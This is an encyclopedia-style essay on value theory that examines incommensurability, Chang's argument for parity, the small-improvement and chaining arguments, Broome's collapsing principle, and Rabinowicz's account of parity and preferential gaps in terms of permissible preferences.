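# Parity, incommensurability and preferential gaps

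## Incommensurable values and the small-improvement argument

Value theory is the study of what makes things good and how good things compare. One of its long-running problems is how to compare two things when neither seems better than the other, yet it seems wrong to call them equally good. Some philosophers say that such things are incommensurable or incomparable, and some say that they are "on a par". Others hold that one thing is better, worse or equally good but nobody knows which, or that these terms are too vague to settle the matter. A related notion, the preferential gap, concerns what a person prefers rather than what is good.

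The stock example comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, but not both. After looking into each carefully, she does not think either would be better for her. If the two careers were exactly equally good, any small advantage on one side ought to decide the matter, but an extra ten dollars a year for the clarinettist would leave her as torn as before.

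The natural step assumes the trichotomy thesis, which Ruth Chang named in her *Introduction* to the 1997 volume *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason*. The thesis says that if two things are comparable, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. For many comparisons, this pattern is uncontroversial. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), give length, weight and age as examples: of any two sticks, either one is longer or they have the same length. Chang objects that philosophers and rational choice theorists have extended the pattern to goodness as if it were part of the meaning of "comparable". She regards the thesis as a substantive claim that needs a defence, and she thinks it is false.

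Comparisons of value also need a respect in which one thing is better than another. In 1997 Chang called this the "covering value"; a later term is "covering consideration". One steel rod can be greater than another in length, mass or conductivity, but it cannot just be greater, and Chang holds that "better" works the same way. Much supposed incomparability disappears once someone specifies the respect. For example, cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift. In the career case, the supposed incomparability remains because the covering consideration is something like goodness as a career, which includes income, enjoyment, independence and much else. Knowing that law is better for income and music for enjoyment doesn't settle how they compare when all of these are taken together.

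Chang calls two things "noncomparable" with respect to a consideration that does not apply to them. For example, fried eggs and the number nine are neither comparable nor incomparable in the beauty of their sound. Nobody has to choose on such a basis, so these cases are not relevant to the career problem.

### No common measure and no comparison

The word "incommensurable" goes back to Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, remarks that the two lengths do have a common measure, because the real numbers measure both. Aristotle applied the idea to goods. He thought some goods were so different that a single unit, such as money, might not measure them all.

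A measure of that kind is a cardinal scale, which gives the size of the difference between two things in units, as a thermometer does. There may well be no such scale for fairness and pleasure, since nobody can sensibly say that fairness is twenty units more valuable. People may still be able to rank a fair arrangement above a pleasant one, because a ranking needs only an order. One act can be morally better than another without being better by a specific number of units.

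Chang therefore separates two words that others had used interchangeably. In her sense, things are incommensurable when no common scale of units measures them both, and incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them with respect to the covering consideration. Roughly, a relation is positive if it describes how two things stand to each other, as "better than" or "as cruel as" does; "not better than" only excludes one way for them to stand. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, because a common scale would rank them. But incommensurable things can still be comparable, which some philosophers have overlooked. Steven Lukes, for example, a contributor to the 1997 volume, assumed that if X is better than Y, there must be some answer, however imprecise, to the question of how much better. Chang replies that the answer need not be a quantity.

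The volume's questions were how anyone can choose between such things and whether such a choice can ever be justified. Chang illustrates the worry with the judge of a piano competition who must give first prize to Anastice or Beatrice. If the two are incomparable in musical talent, the judge can still award the prize, but nothing about musical talent will justify giving it to Anastice, and pointing to her delightful phrasing will not satisfy Beatrice. Chang concludes that incomparability would put a choice beyond justification. She also argues, in her Oxford thesis *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), that bearers of value are never incomparable, so the problem never arises.

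Two of the contributors, Donald Regan and Elizabeth Anderson, hold sharply opposed views. Regan holds that everything is comparable in the strict sense that, of any two things, either one is better or they are equally good. On his view, the would-be clarinettist faces an ordinary comparison that has an answer, though she may be unable to find it. Anderson starts from the thought that a thing is good if it is rational to value it, and she infers that when a comparison has no practical point, there is no truth about how the things compare. Ranking all the world's works of art by intrinsic merit would be pointless, so on her view no correct ranking exists. In a harder case, a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks that in ordinary moral thought people ask what the woman owes to each, rather than weighing the mother against the friend. On this account,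 a choice can be fully justified without any comparison of overall value.

The disagreement is over whether facts about which thing is better depend on anyone having a use for them. Anderson's cases where comparing is supposed to be pointless are the weaker part of her position, because it is easy to imagine a point to it. In Chang's example, the editor of an anthology of the world's greatest limericks has good reason to compare limericks. The case of the mother and the friend is more persuasive, but it seems to show that people sometimes ought not to decide by comparing, even though a comparison might have had a result.

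### Raz's account

Raz set out his view in "Value Incommensurability: Some Preliminaries" (1985) and in chapter 13 of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He defines two options as incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not of equal value. He uses "incomparable" as a synonym, which is harmless if the trichotomy thesis is true. But if there is some further way for options to be comparable, a pair could be incommensurable in Raz's sense and still be comparable.

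He adds a test, which he calls the "mark of incommensurability". Two options, neither better than the other, are incommensurable if there is, or could be, another option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. Nobody has to offer the clarinettist her extra ten dollars. It is enough that a career with the extra pay is possible and would still not be better than the lawyer's.

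Raz also argues for incommensurability from friendship and marriage, without relying on small improvements. Most people would find it insulting to be offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz attributes this indignation to what the exchange would symbolise, and holds that judging companionship and money to be incommensurable is part of what it takes to have a companion. Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability* (2001) reports his view that a person without these responses cannot be a friend and has only other kinds of relationship, though she need not be irrational. Raz also rejects the simpler explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would imply that everyone who gives up company for money acts against reason, which he does not believe.

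Chang raises several objections to Raz's view. A woman who judges that a friendship is worth more than a dollar does not thereby lose all her friends. Even if friends did have to judge friendship and money incomparable, that judgement might be false. Raz's view also seems to make incommensurability relative to the social conventions a person has joined, so that friendship and money could be incomparable for one person and comparable for another. The strongest objection concerns the husband's indignation. He is insulted by the suggestion that money might be good enough. That reaction fits the belief that his marriage is worth far more than the money, which could not be true if the two were incomparable. His continued refusal as the sum rises looks like Raz's mark of incommensurability, but he would also keep refusing if the marriage were simply better. The two careers are a clearer example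 because nothing suggests that either ranks above the other.

### The argument, premise by premise

Chang gave the reasoning behind Raz's mark its current name, the small-improvement argument. Let x be the clarinettist's career, y the lawyer's career, and x+ the clarinettist's career with slightly better pay. "Better" means better as a career for this person.

1. x is not better than y.
2. y is not better than x.
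3. x+ is better than x.
4. x+ is not better than y.
5. If two things are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.
6. So x and y are not equally good.

If x and y were equally good, then x+, which is better than x, would also be better than y, by premise 5. This contradicts premise 4, so x and y are not equally good. This step does not use premises 1 and 2, which exclude the other two relations. Given all five premises, none of the three relations holds between x and y.

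In an invented example, a person compares a career in an orchestra that pays 60,000 dollars a year with one in a law firm that pays 150,000, and judges that neither is better. The orchestra career would be better at 60,010 dollars than at 60,000, everything else being the same, but she does not judge that it would then be better than the law career. If the two careers had been equal, the extra ten dollars would have made the orchestra career better than the law career, so they were not equal.

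Large changes in pay do change her judgement. The orchestra would be clearly worse at 10,000 dollars a year and clearly better at 400,000. There is a band between those figures, probably a wide one, in which a small raise or cut does not change her judgement.

The argument is older than Raz, and its early forms were about preference. Leonard Savage hinted at it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) with a test for indifference: if a person is indifferent between two acts, a small bonus on either one should be enough to make her choose it. R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. De Sousa (1974), in *The Good and the True*, described a person who hesitates over a sum of money and still hesitates when the sum goes up, so by Savage's test she was not indifferent. In the 1980s Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the argument to value.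 Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, use a close variant of Raz's example, a choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet, with a one-dollar rise in salary as the small improvement.

The argument is harder to defend when it is about value rather than preference. If de Sousa's hesitant person has no preference after the rise, that is a fact about her. (Whether rationality requires complete preferences is a separate question.) For the value version to work, it must be true that neither career is better, and her hesitation doesn't establish this because she could be wrong.

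### What a critic can deny

Premise 3 looks the safest, but it can be disputed. In a proposal described by Andersson and Herlitz, Nien-hê Hsieh suggests that values are "clumpy", meaning that things fall into clumps and are not ranked within them. If careers fall into clumps, an extra ten dollars may not make a career any better, in which case x+ and x are equally good. The obvious reply is to make the improvement larger. An extra thousand dollars a year is a real gain to most clarinettists, but for many people it would still not settle the choice.

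Premise 5 holds for exact equality but not for loose equality. People often call two things equally good when they mean that the difference is small, and this loose equality is not transitive. A man can be about as tall as his brother, and his brother about as tall as a cousin, without the man being about as tall as the cousin. This is no reason to reject premise 5, because the equality in the trichotomy thesis is exact.

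One can also reject every instance of the small-improvement argument at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), along with Regan, for the view that the relevant concepts or natural language do not allow for incommensurability. On one argument of this kind, it is a matter of logic that, of any two things, one has a given quality to at least the same degree as the other. If that is right, at least one premise must be false in every example, but we would still need to explain why the premises all look so plausible.

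The main objection to the argument is that ignorance would explain the person's judgments. Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the person cannot tell. Suppose that more pay always makes the music career better. If the trichotomy thesis holds and the careers are comparable at every salary, the ranking switches somewhere in the salary band. If it switches at 71,300 dollars, the lawyer's career is better than the orchestra at both 60,000 and 60,010, and premise 2 is false. If it switches at 52,000, the orchestra is already better at 60,000, and premise 1 is false. If the careers are exactly equal at 60,000, the extra ten dollars does make music better, and premise 4 is false. Exact equality would be a remarkable coincidence, so a trichotomist would most naturally say that one career is almost certainly better and that the person does not know which.

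Regan's version of the objection is about what a person is justified in claiming. He points out that the examples that fit the argument always involve very different things, which are hard to compare correctly. This difficulty is a reason to be unsure whether law is better, but it doesn't justify asserting that law is not better, as premise 2 does.

Some of the person's ignorance is ordinary, since she cannot know whether the orchestra will fold or whether she will tire of drafting contracts. But a defender of the argument can stipulate that she knows how each career would go. For Regan's objection to succeed, there must still be a fact, hidden from her, about which career is better.

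Chang replies with cases in which it is hard to believe that there is such a fact. In her main example from 1997, an appointments committee has to compare two philosophers for a chair. Eunice works on metaphysics and Janice works on ethics. The members have read all the written work, sought opinions from across the country and argued calmly and at length. They conclude that neither candidate is more talented than the other. Chang insists that reaching this conclusion differs from not knowing who is more talented, and that the committee's care gives the conclusion at least some warrant. A small improvement in one candidate would still not make her better than the other.

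She also argues from a person's own tastes. Someone drinks a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to him, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would not taste better than the coffee either. He has no outside expert to consult and no future to predict, so it is odd to tell him that either the coffee or the first tea really does taste better to him and he has missed it.

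A trichotomist can point out that people misjudge small differences in their own enjoyment and may give different verdicts on different mornings. But the position now includes an error theory, on which many careful people are wrong in the same way about many cases. Chang adds that this error becomes harder to believe the more firmly the trichotomy is supposed to hold. If the trichotomy were a conceptual truth, competent users of the concept should feel some pull towards it in the coffee case, and they mostly do not. The ignorance objection remains serious for careers, where so much is unknown, but it is much weaker for tastes, and the small-improvement argument needs only one sound example.

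Even a sound example shows only that neither x nor y is better and that they are not equally good. Raz infers that they are incomparable, but this inference requires the trichotomy thesis, and a case of Chang's makes it look hasty. The case compares Eunice with a second metaphysician, Eunice*, who is slightly more proficient technically and slightly less clear as a writer. Neither is the more talented philosopher. If Eunice improved very slightly, it would seem reasonable to deny that she had become better than Eunice*, so by the small-improvement argument the two were not exactly equal before. Yet they are so alike in merit that it would be very strange to call them incomparable.

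## Chang's argument that being on a par is a fourth relation

Mozart and Michelangelo are harder to compare than Eunice and Eunice*, who work in the same field. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that we can still compare the two artists' creativity, even if neither was more creative and they were not exactly equal. If she is right, and if the small-improvement argument has excluded "better", "worse" and "equally good", then some other positive relation holds between them, which she calls being on a par.

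Chang argues that the dispute is about more than the word "comparable", even though some philosophers define that word by the three familiar relations. She imagines a person who recognises only "better" and "worse" and calls everything else incomparable. That person has overlooked equality, not just chosen a different definition. Chang thinks that defenders of the trichotomy thesis have overlooked parity in the same way.

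### The chaining argument

Chang imagines a very bad sculptor, Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang then connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo by a long series of possible sculptors, each of whom differs slightly from his neighbours in one respect of creativity and matches them in all the others.

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
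2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi.
3. A series of small changes, each in a single respect, leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
5. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
6. So a positive relation other than the usual three holds between them.

Premise 4 applies what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, which she supports largely by appeal to intuition. Suppose that the five-hundredth sculptor is less creative than Mozart, and that the next sculptor is the same except that his poses are slightly more inventive. It is hard to believe that so small a difference makes him impossible to compare with Mozart.

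Chang's argument does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, she would not need the series, since Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi and Talentlessi with Michelangelo. No believer in incomparability would accept that assumption, because almost any two good things are both better than some third thing and would therefore be comparable.

Chang restricts the principle. Many economists from the 1930s on held that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's. They could still rank social states by a Pareto rule, on which one state is better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If one state gives two people 10 and 9 units of well-being and a second gives them 9 and 10, the rule ranks neither above the other, and they are incomparable. Raising the first person's well-being in the second state from 9 to 10 gives 10 and 10, which is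 better than 10 and 9, so one small change in one respect turns incomparability into comparability.

The principle therefore fails where a rule of this kind fixes the comparison. Chang applies it only where we compare things by balancing one respect against another, such as a career's salary against its working conditions. She allows that things may be incomparable where no such balancing is possible, and she thinks we have to examine each hard case to see which kind it is.

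A long series of small changes can also introduce a new value. If a lawyer's salary rises from 82,000 dollars to 515,600, she joins the very rich, and being very rich may matter in its own right. The first and last careers in the series then differ in more than the amount of pay. Chang accepts that some series fail for this reason, but her argument requires only one that doesn't.

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objects that small steps can change the kind of comparison we have to make. A career that is worse than another in both pay and conditions is simply worse, but once its pay rises above the other's, we have to weigh pay against conditions, and whether we can do that is the point in dispute. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also objects to Chang's argument that the items are not incomparable.

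Boot's objection is awkward for Chang because her restriction assumes that people can balance the respects in question. She can reply that people often do, since most would give up a little pay for much better working conditions. Boot answers that we can ignore a trivial difference in pay without weighing it against anything. This is reasonable for a few cents but less convincing for a few hundred dollars.

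### Is the chain a sorites?

A sorites argument repeats a harmless-looking step until it reaches a false conclusion. For example, a person with one pound is not rich, and one more pound never makes anyone rich, so a person with a million pounds is not rich. This argument fails because "rich" is vague. Chang's argument has the same form, as she acknowledges, but so do some sound arguments. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number we reach in this way is a natural number.

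The issue, then, is whether "comparable" is vague. Chang suggests that it is not, because things can be more or less bald but not more or less comparable. She admits that this may not be decisive and relies mainly on the claim that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative".

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, finds a gap in that defence. Mozart and Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable even if the range of sculptors incomparable with Mozart has a vague boundary. Between Talentlessi and Michelangelo there would then be some sculptors whose comparability with Mozart was indeterminate. Michelangelo would be well past them, just as a millionaire is well past the vague boundary of "rich". The chaining argument would be a sorites, and premise 4 would seem compelling for the same reason that "one more pound never makes anyone rich" does.

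Suppose instead that "comparable with Mozart" is precise. An opponent who believes in incomparability must then say that comparability stops at some exact sculptor. Premise 4 rules this out, so anyone who accepts it has already given up the opponent's view, and the chain adds nothing. Elson does not claim to have refuted parity, or even to have proved that the chain is a sorites. Proving that would require already knowing that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, just as everyone already knows that a millionaire is rich.

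The objection seems right, because the chain gives someone who believes in incomparability with vague boundaries no reason to change their mind. But Talentlessi is still a useful example without the chain. He works in a different art from Mozart and is clearly less creative than him, so a difference of art cannot be enough to make two artists incomparable. Those who think Michelangelo is incomparable with Mozart need some other explanation. The objection also doesn't affect the case of Eunice and Eunice*, because we can see that they are comparable without a chain.

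### Hard cases as borderline cases

John Broome offers a rival explanation in "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?", his essay in the 1997 volume. He holds that hard cases are borderline cases of "better than". On this view, it is neither true nor false that the orchestra is a better career than the law firm.

Broome's original argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle, which applies to comparisons of any quality. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, states it as follows: if it is false that y is more F than x, and not false that x is more F than y, then it is true that x is more F than y. The claim that y is more F has been ruled out and the claim that x is more F has not, so x has the better standing. Broome thinks this should be enough to make x more F than y.

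The salary example shows how the principle works. Suppose that when the orchestra pays between 50,000 and 200,000 dollars, it is definitely true that neither career is better and that they are not equally good. At 400,000, the orchestra is definitely better. It is hard to believe that the change comes at an exact dollar, so at some salary in between, say 250,000, it should be indeterminate whether the orchestra is better. But it is false that the law firm is better at 250,000, because it was not better at 200,000 and the orchestra now pays more. The collapsing principle then implies that the orchestra is better at 250,000, which contradicts the supposition that this was indeterminate.

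The same contradiction arises at any other salary in the blurred edge, and similar reasoning applies at the bottom of the band. So any band in which definitely neither career is better and they are not equal must have sharp edges. If the edges are vague, there is no such band, and wherever it is indeterminate whether the orchestra is better, it is also indeterminate whether the law firm is. The argument rules out both parity and incomparability, since both require it to be definitely true that neither career is better.

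The collapsing principle has counterexamples, however. Garcia and Werkmaster (2024) discuss one that Johan Gustafsson published in *Utilitas* in 2013. Two suitors differ at most in baldness. The first is definitely not bald, and the second is a borderline case. Suppose baldness makes a man a worse suitor. It is false that the second man is the better suitor, and not false that the first is, so the principle implies that the first is definitely better. But he is better only if the second man is bald, which is indeterminate. Garcia and Werkmaster find such examples fairly convincing, though open to dispute because the examples rely on ideas about indeterminacy.

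In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson offers another, about holidays. He prefers any large country to any that is not large, and size makes no further difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. The collapsing principle implies that France is definitely a better destination than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely a better destination than France, which requires France to be definitely not large.

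In a chapter of the volume that Andersson and Herlitz edited, Broome now accepts that Elson's example is sound and that the principle is not universally true, though he thinks it may hold in common cases. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, propose a weaker version, on which x must be either better than y or equally good. This avoids Elson's contradiction and would still exclude parity, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. Broome's argument began as a proof that parity is impossible, but it now gives only some reason to doubt that parity exists. The vagueness account does not depend on this argument, and Elson defends the account without it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

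### Settling the question with a coin

Chang agrees that evaluative words can be vague. In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, she imagines adding perfume to excrement drop by drop, and says it is arbitrary which drop stops the smell from being disgusting. She denies that hard comparisons are like this, mainly because of how one could settle them.

Chang imagines that Jack has to sort things into two piles by whether a description is true of them, and that nothing else depends on how he sorts. Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, and Jack knows all the facts about his hair. Jack may as well decide by tossing a coin. If he puts Herbert in the "bald" pile and Jill puts him in the other, they have no real disagreement. Jack then has to sort Mozart and Michelangelo by whether Mozart was more creative. If he tosses a coin, the question is still open, and if Jill sorts the pair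 differently, they have something to argue about. Chang calls what is left open a "resolutional remainder".

Some defenders of vagueness attribute the difference to the stakes. They say people feel uneasy about tossing a coin to choose between careers because careers matter so much. Chang replies with the example of a teacher who has to judge which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful. Very little depends on the answer, but tossing a coin still wouldn't settle it.

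A more promising reply is that "more creative" is vague about how much weight to give originality, technique and so on, and that each set of weights is one way of making it precise. Chang answers that people argue about which weights are right, whereas nobody argues about which precise meaning of "bald" is right. A defender of the vagueness view can say that evaluative words have a special kind of vagueness that leaves room for such argument, but Chang would then want them to explain what that kind is.

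Her test shows that the comparison of Mozart with Michelangelo differs from the case of Herbert, but it is poor evidence for parity in particular. Tossing a coin would leave the question just as open if Mozart was in fact more creative and nobody could find this out, or if the two were incomparable. The test counts against ordinary vagueness, but Chang still needs the chain argument against incomparability and a separate argument against ignorance.

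### The case for universal comparability

All of this assumes that the small-improvement argument succeeds. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl reject it in *The case for comparability* because they hold that every comparative expression obeys a principle they call Comparability: if each of two things is at least as F as itself, then one of the two is at least as F as the other. The opening condition excludes things that are not F to any degree. For example, the number nine does not sound beautiful to any degree. If the principle is true of "good", nothing is on a par and nothing is incomparable.

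Dorr and colleagues argue that some inferences that seem obviously valid depend on the principle, and that exceptions to it would have absurd consequences. In a companion paper, they state the principle roughly as the claim that if two things are not equally F, one must be more F than the other, and they add that linguists who study the meaning of comparatives widely assume this.

It is hard to deny that if two people are not equally tall, one of them is taller. It also sounds odd to say that two artists are not equally creative but that neither is more creative, and a defender of parity ought to explain why. Chang would answer that the pattern belongs to quantities such as length, where differences in kind don't complicate the comparison. The dispute is therefore partly about whether "better" has the same logic as "longer". Evidence from grammar supports Dorr and colleagues, while the tea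 and coffee case supports Chang.

Some of their arguments start from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which says that anything good is better than anything that is not good. This is hard to combine with incomparability or parity, though it looks trivial. It implies that if neither of two careers is better, they must both be good or both not good. So if the law career is good, every orchestra career in the salary band must be good too, including the worst paid. Any career that is neither better nor worse than the worst-paid orchestra career must then be good as well, and after repeating this step enough times we might have to call some quite bad careers good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparability. Parity faces the same difficulty, so Chang would also benefit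 if the response succeeds.

### Parity and justified choice

Parity matters to Chang largely because she thinks that a choice between incomparable options cannot be justified. If Anastice and Beatrice are on a par in musical talent, the judge of the piano competition can justify choosing Anastice by telling Beatrice that she compared them and that Anastice was no less talented. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) writes that parity gives practical reason a "voice" in hard cases, and she broadly agrees that a person choosing between two options on a par may rationally choose either.

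Boot doubts that this helps the judge, because the reasons for choosing Anastice do not outweigh the reasons for choosing Beatrice, whether the two are on a par or incomparable. The choice therefore depends on the judge's will, and Boot concludes that the choice is not completely justified. This standard seems too strict, because it would also count against choosing between two identical tins of soup. Finding that the two are on a par would also give the judge information that finding them incomparable would not. Chang later describes things on a par as being in the same neighbourhood of value, so the judge would know that the winner's talent is in the same range as Beatrice's.

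In her chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, Chang describes two ways to choose between options that are on a par. A person may commit herself to one of them, or to some feature of it, and so create a new reason in its favour. Or she may "drift", choosing an option for the reasons it already has, without committing herself. Suppose someone chooses interior design over banking and is then offered the same banking job without its year-end bonus. She may rationally take it, even though she could have had it with the bonus a moment earlier. Chang thinks this is right, because rational people can change direction in life even if they lose something by it.

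Broome thinks that choices like these must include a mistake. His example is Sartre's student in wartime France, who can stay with his mother or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. One day a fairly safe route is open, and he stays. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he leaves. If "better" is merely vague, then on every way of making it precise, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. So one of his two choices was wrong, although it may be indeterminate which. If staying was instead on a par with both journeys, neither choice was wrong. Chang's view is plausible if the student committed himself overnight to fighting for France, but less so if he drifted both times and now faces a more dangerous journey for no better reason than he had the day before.

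## Rabinowicz's definition of parity by permissible preferences

Chang argues for parity mostly by ruling out the alternatives, which leaves it unclear what parity consists in. Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, has proposed a definition. Roughly, two things are on a par if a rational person who knows both may prefer either one. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2008) wants to show that the idea makes sense and that parity differs from incomparability, but he does not try to prove that anything is on a par.

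### The fitting-attitude analysis

The definition belongs to an older tradition, the fitting-attitude analysis of value. On this analysis, as Rabinowicz explains in *Value* (2013), to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude. An admirable person, for example, is one whom it is fitting to admire. For "better", the attitude is preference. Franz Brentano wrote in 1889 that to call one good better than another is to say that it is correct to prefer the first for its own sake. A. C. Ewing, Allan Gibbard and T. M. Scanlon later defended similar views. Scanlon calls his version the "buck-passing" account because the reasons to favour a thing come from its other features, not from its value. The clarinettist's reasons to want a musical career include the music and the independence, and the career is good because such features make it fitting to want.

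The analysis needs some restrictions. Suppose someone offers a woman money to prefer a cup of mud to a cup of coffee. The offer gives her a reason to prefer the mud, but it doesn't make the mud any better. Only reasons that come from the items being compared should count, though Rabinowicz admits that it is hard to say precisely which reasons those are. The person must also be familiar with both items, since nobody is irrational for failing to prefer a career she has never heard of. Finally, the definition would be circular if preferring x meant judging that x is better, so in 2008 Rabinowicz treated a preference as a disposition to choose.

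### What one ought to prefer and what one may prefer

Earlier writers in this tradition asked which preference a person ought to have. Joshua Gert, in "Value and Parity" (2004), also asked which preferences she may have. He pointed out that two people can have the same information and the same standards and still prefer different things, without either of them making a mistake. Rabinowicz takes over this distinction:

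- x is better than y if and only if one ought to prefer x to y.
- x and y are equally good if and only if one ought to be indifferent between them.
- x and y are on a par if and only if one may prefer x to y and one may also prefer y to x.

"Ought" and "may" are about rationality here, not morality. Each preference is permissible on its own, but nobody may have both at once. Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations – Old Wine in New Barrels*, suggests that both might be permissible because, when one thing is better in some respects and worse in others, there may be several equally justifiable ways to weigh those respects. For example, one person may give more weight to the independence of a musical career and another to the security of a legal one.

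A defender of the trichotomy thesis, such as Regan, can accept all three definitions and deny that opposite preferences are ever both permissible. Gert thought he was defending the thesis, because his account uses only the usual three attitudes: preferring x, preferring y and being indifferent. Chang replied that Gert had not explained parity away, just as defining every colour by its wavelength would not show that red is not a colour. Rabinowicz agrees that Gert's account yields a fourth relation. He also drops an extra condition from Gert's definition of parity. The condition implies that anything better than one of two things on a par is better than the other, which would exclude the small improvements that originally suggested parity.

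### Why Gert's intervals fail

Gert gives each thing a range of permissible strengths of preference and assumes that a person may combine any strength in one range with any strength in the other. If x's range is 10 to 40 and y's is 5 to 30, a person may prefer x, with strengths of 30 for x and 10 for y, or prefer y, with strengths of 15 for x and 25 for y. By Gert's Range Rule, x is better than y if and only if the bottom of x's range is above the top of y's, as it would be if y's range were 5 to 9.

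Rabinowicz tests the rule with two holidays. Let x be a trip to Australia and y a trip to South Africa, and let x+ and y+ be the same trips with a 100-dollar bonus. Each trip is better with the bonus than without it. But the bonus is too small to make x+ better than y, or y+ better than x. The Range Rule cannot allow this:

1. x+ is better than x, so the bottom of x+ is above the top of x.
2. y+ is better than y, so the bottom of y+ is above the top of y.
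3. Either the top of x is at least as high as the top of y, or the top of y is at least as high as the top of x.
4. If the top of x is at least as high, then by step 1 the bottom of x+ is above the top of y, so x+ is better than y.
5. If the top of y is at least as high, then by step 2 the bottom of y+ is above the top of x, so y+ is better than x.

The Range Rule gives a small bonus far too much weight. If the range for Australia is 10 to 30, the range with the bonus should be about 11 to 31, but the rule requires it to start above 30.

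If the rule were weakened so that x is better if both ends of its range are higher, the model would permit a person to prefer the worse trip. Gert lets people combine strengths freely, so she could have a preference of strength 30 for the plain trip and of strength 11 for the trip with the bonus.

The weaker rule also gives wrong results in an example of Chang's. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste, and that a blend of any two is better than either alone but not better than the third. Under the weaker rule, two juices are on a par only if one's range lies inside the other's, so the ranges might be 10 to 30 for apple, 12 to 28 for orange and 14 to 26 for pineapple. If a blend of apple and pineapple is better than both, its range must start at 14 or higher and end at 30 or higher. The blend is then better than orange too, which contradicts the example.

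### Orderings in place of ranges

Rabinowicz's solution is to ask which rankings of all the things together are permissible. He calls the class of permissible preference orderings K. An ordering may contain a gap, where neither of two things is above the other and they are not level. Within each ordering, preference must be transitive, and so must indifference. He then defines the relations of value as follows:

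- x is better than y if x is above y in every ordering in K.
- x and y are equally good if they are level in every ordering in K.
- x and y are on a par if x is above y in one ordering in K and below y in another.
- x and y are incomparable if every ordering in K has a gap between them.
- x and y are weakly incomparable if at least one ordering in K has a gap between them.

The holidays are now easy to represent. Suppose that K contains just two orderings, with ">" for "preferred to":

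- x+ > x > y+ > y
- y+ > y > x+ > x

A person with the first ordering prefers Australia even if only South Africa comes with the bonus, and a person with the second has the opposite preference. Both prefer either trip with the bonus to the same trip without it, so x+ is better than x, and y+ is better than y. The two orderings disagree about all four pairs of one Australian and one South African trip, so the trips in each pair are on a par. Neither ordering contains a gap, so two things can be on a par even if everyone has a definite preference between them.

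Rabinowicz's model resembles the vagueness account, with permissible orderings in place of ways of making "better" precise. But in his model the claim that Australia is better is false rather than indeterminate, because it is permissible to prefer South Africa.

The orderings also bear on which choices a person can justify. Suppose that some permissible orderings put law first, legal work for orchestras second and playing the clarinet last, and that all the others reverse this order. Legal work for orchestras is then on a par with each of the other two careers. On Chang's view, one can justify choosing an option if it is comparable with every alternative and worse than none, so one could justify choosing legal work for orchestras. But every permissible ordering ranks another career above it, and Rabinowicz doubts that choosing such an option could be justified. He tentatively suggests that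 an option is worth choosing if some permissible ordering ranks nothing above it.

### Fifteen relations

A person comparing x and y can prefer x, prefer y, be indifferent or have a preferential gap. For Rabinowicz, the value relation between x and y depends on which of these four attitudes are permissible. At least one must be, since K, the class of permissible preference orderings, is not empty. A set of four attitudes has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty subsets, so there are fifteen basic relations.

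| Permissible attitudes | Relation of x to y |
|---|---|
| prefer x | better |
| indifferent | equally good |
| prefer y | worse |
| prefer x, indifferent | at least as good |
| prefer y, indifferent | at most as good |
| prefer x, prefer y | on a par |
| prefer x, prefer y, indifferent | on a par |
| prefer x, prefer y, gap | on a par |
| all four | on a par |
| prefer x, gap | no usual name |
| prefer y, gap | no usual name |
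| indifferent, gap | no usual name |
| prefer x, indifferent, gap | no usual name |
| prefer y, indifferent, gap | no usual name |
| gap | incomparable |

Parity thus covers four of the fifteen relations. In the fourth row, surprisingly, x is at least as good as y without being better than y or equally good. "At least as good" usually means "better or equally good", and Rabinowicz thinks we should give up that definition.

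The table lists the logically possible relations, some of which may never occur. One might expect that if it is permissible to prefer either of two things, it is also permissible to be indifferent between them, which would exclude two of the four kinds of parity. David Braddon-Mitchell jokingly offered Rabinowicz a counterexample. It is permissible to prefer analytic philosophy to continental philosophy, or the reverse, but it seems irrational for someone who knows both to be indifferent.

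### Preferential gaps and incomparability

Rabinowicz calls the fourth attitude a "preferential gap". (Gustafsson and Thornley instead use the term for a lack of preference that persists when an option is slightly improved.) An indifferent person is equally prepared to choose either option and simply picks one. A person with a gap sees reasons on both sides and cannot, or will not, balance them against each other. If she has to choose, she does so without resolving the conflict.

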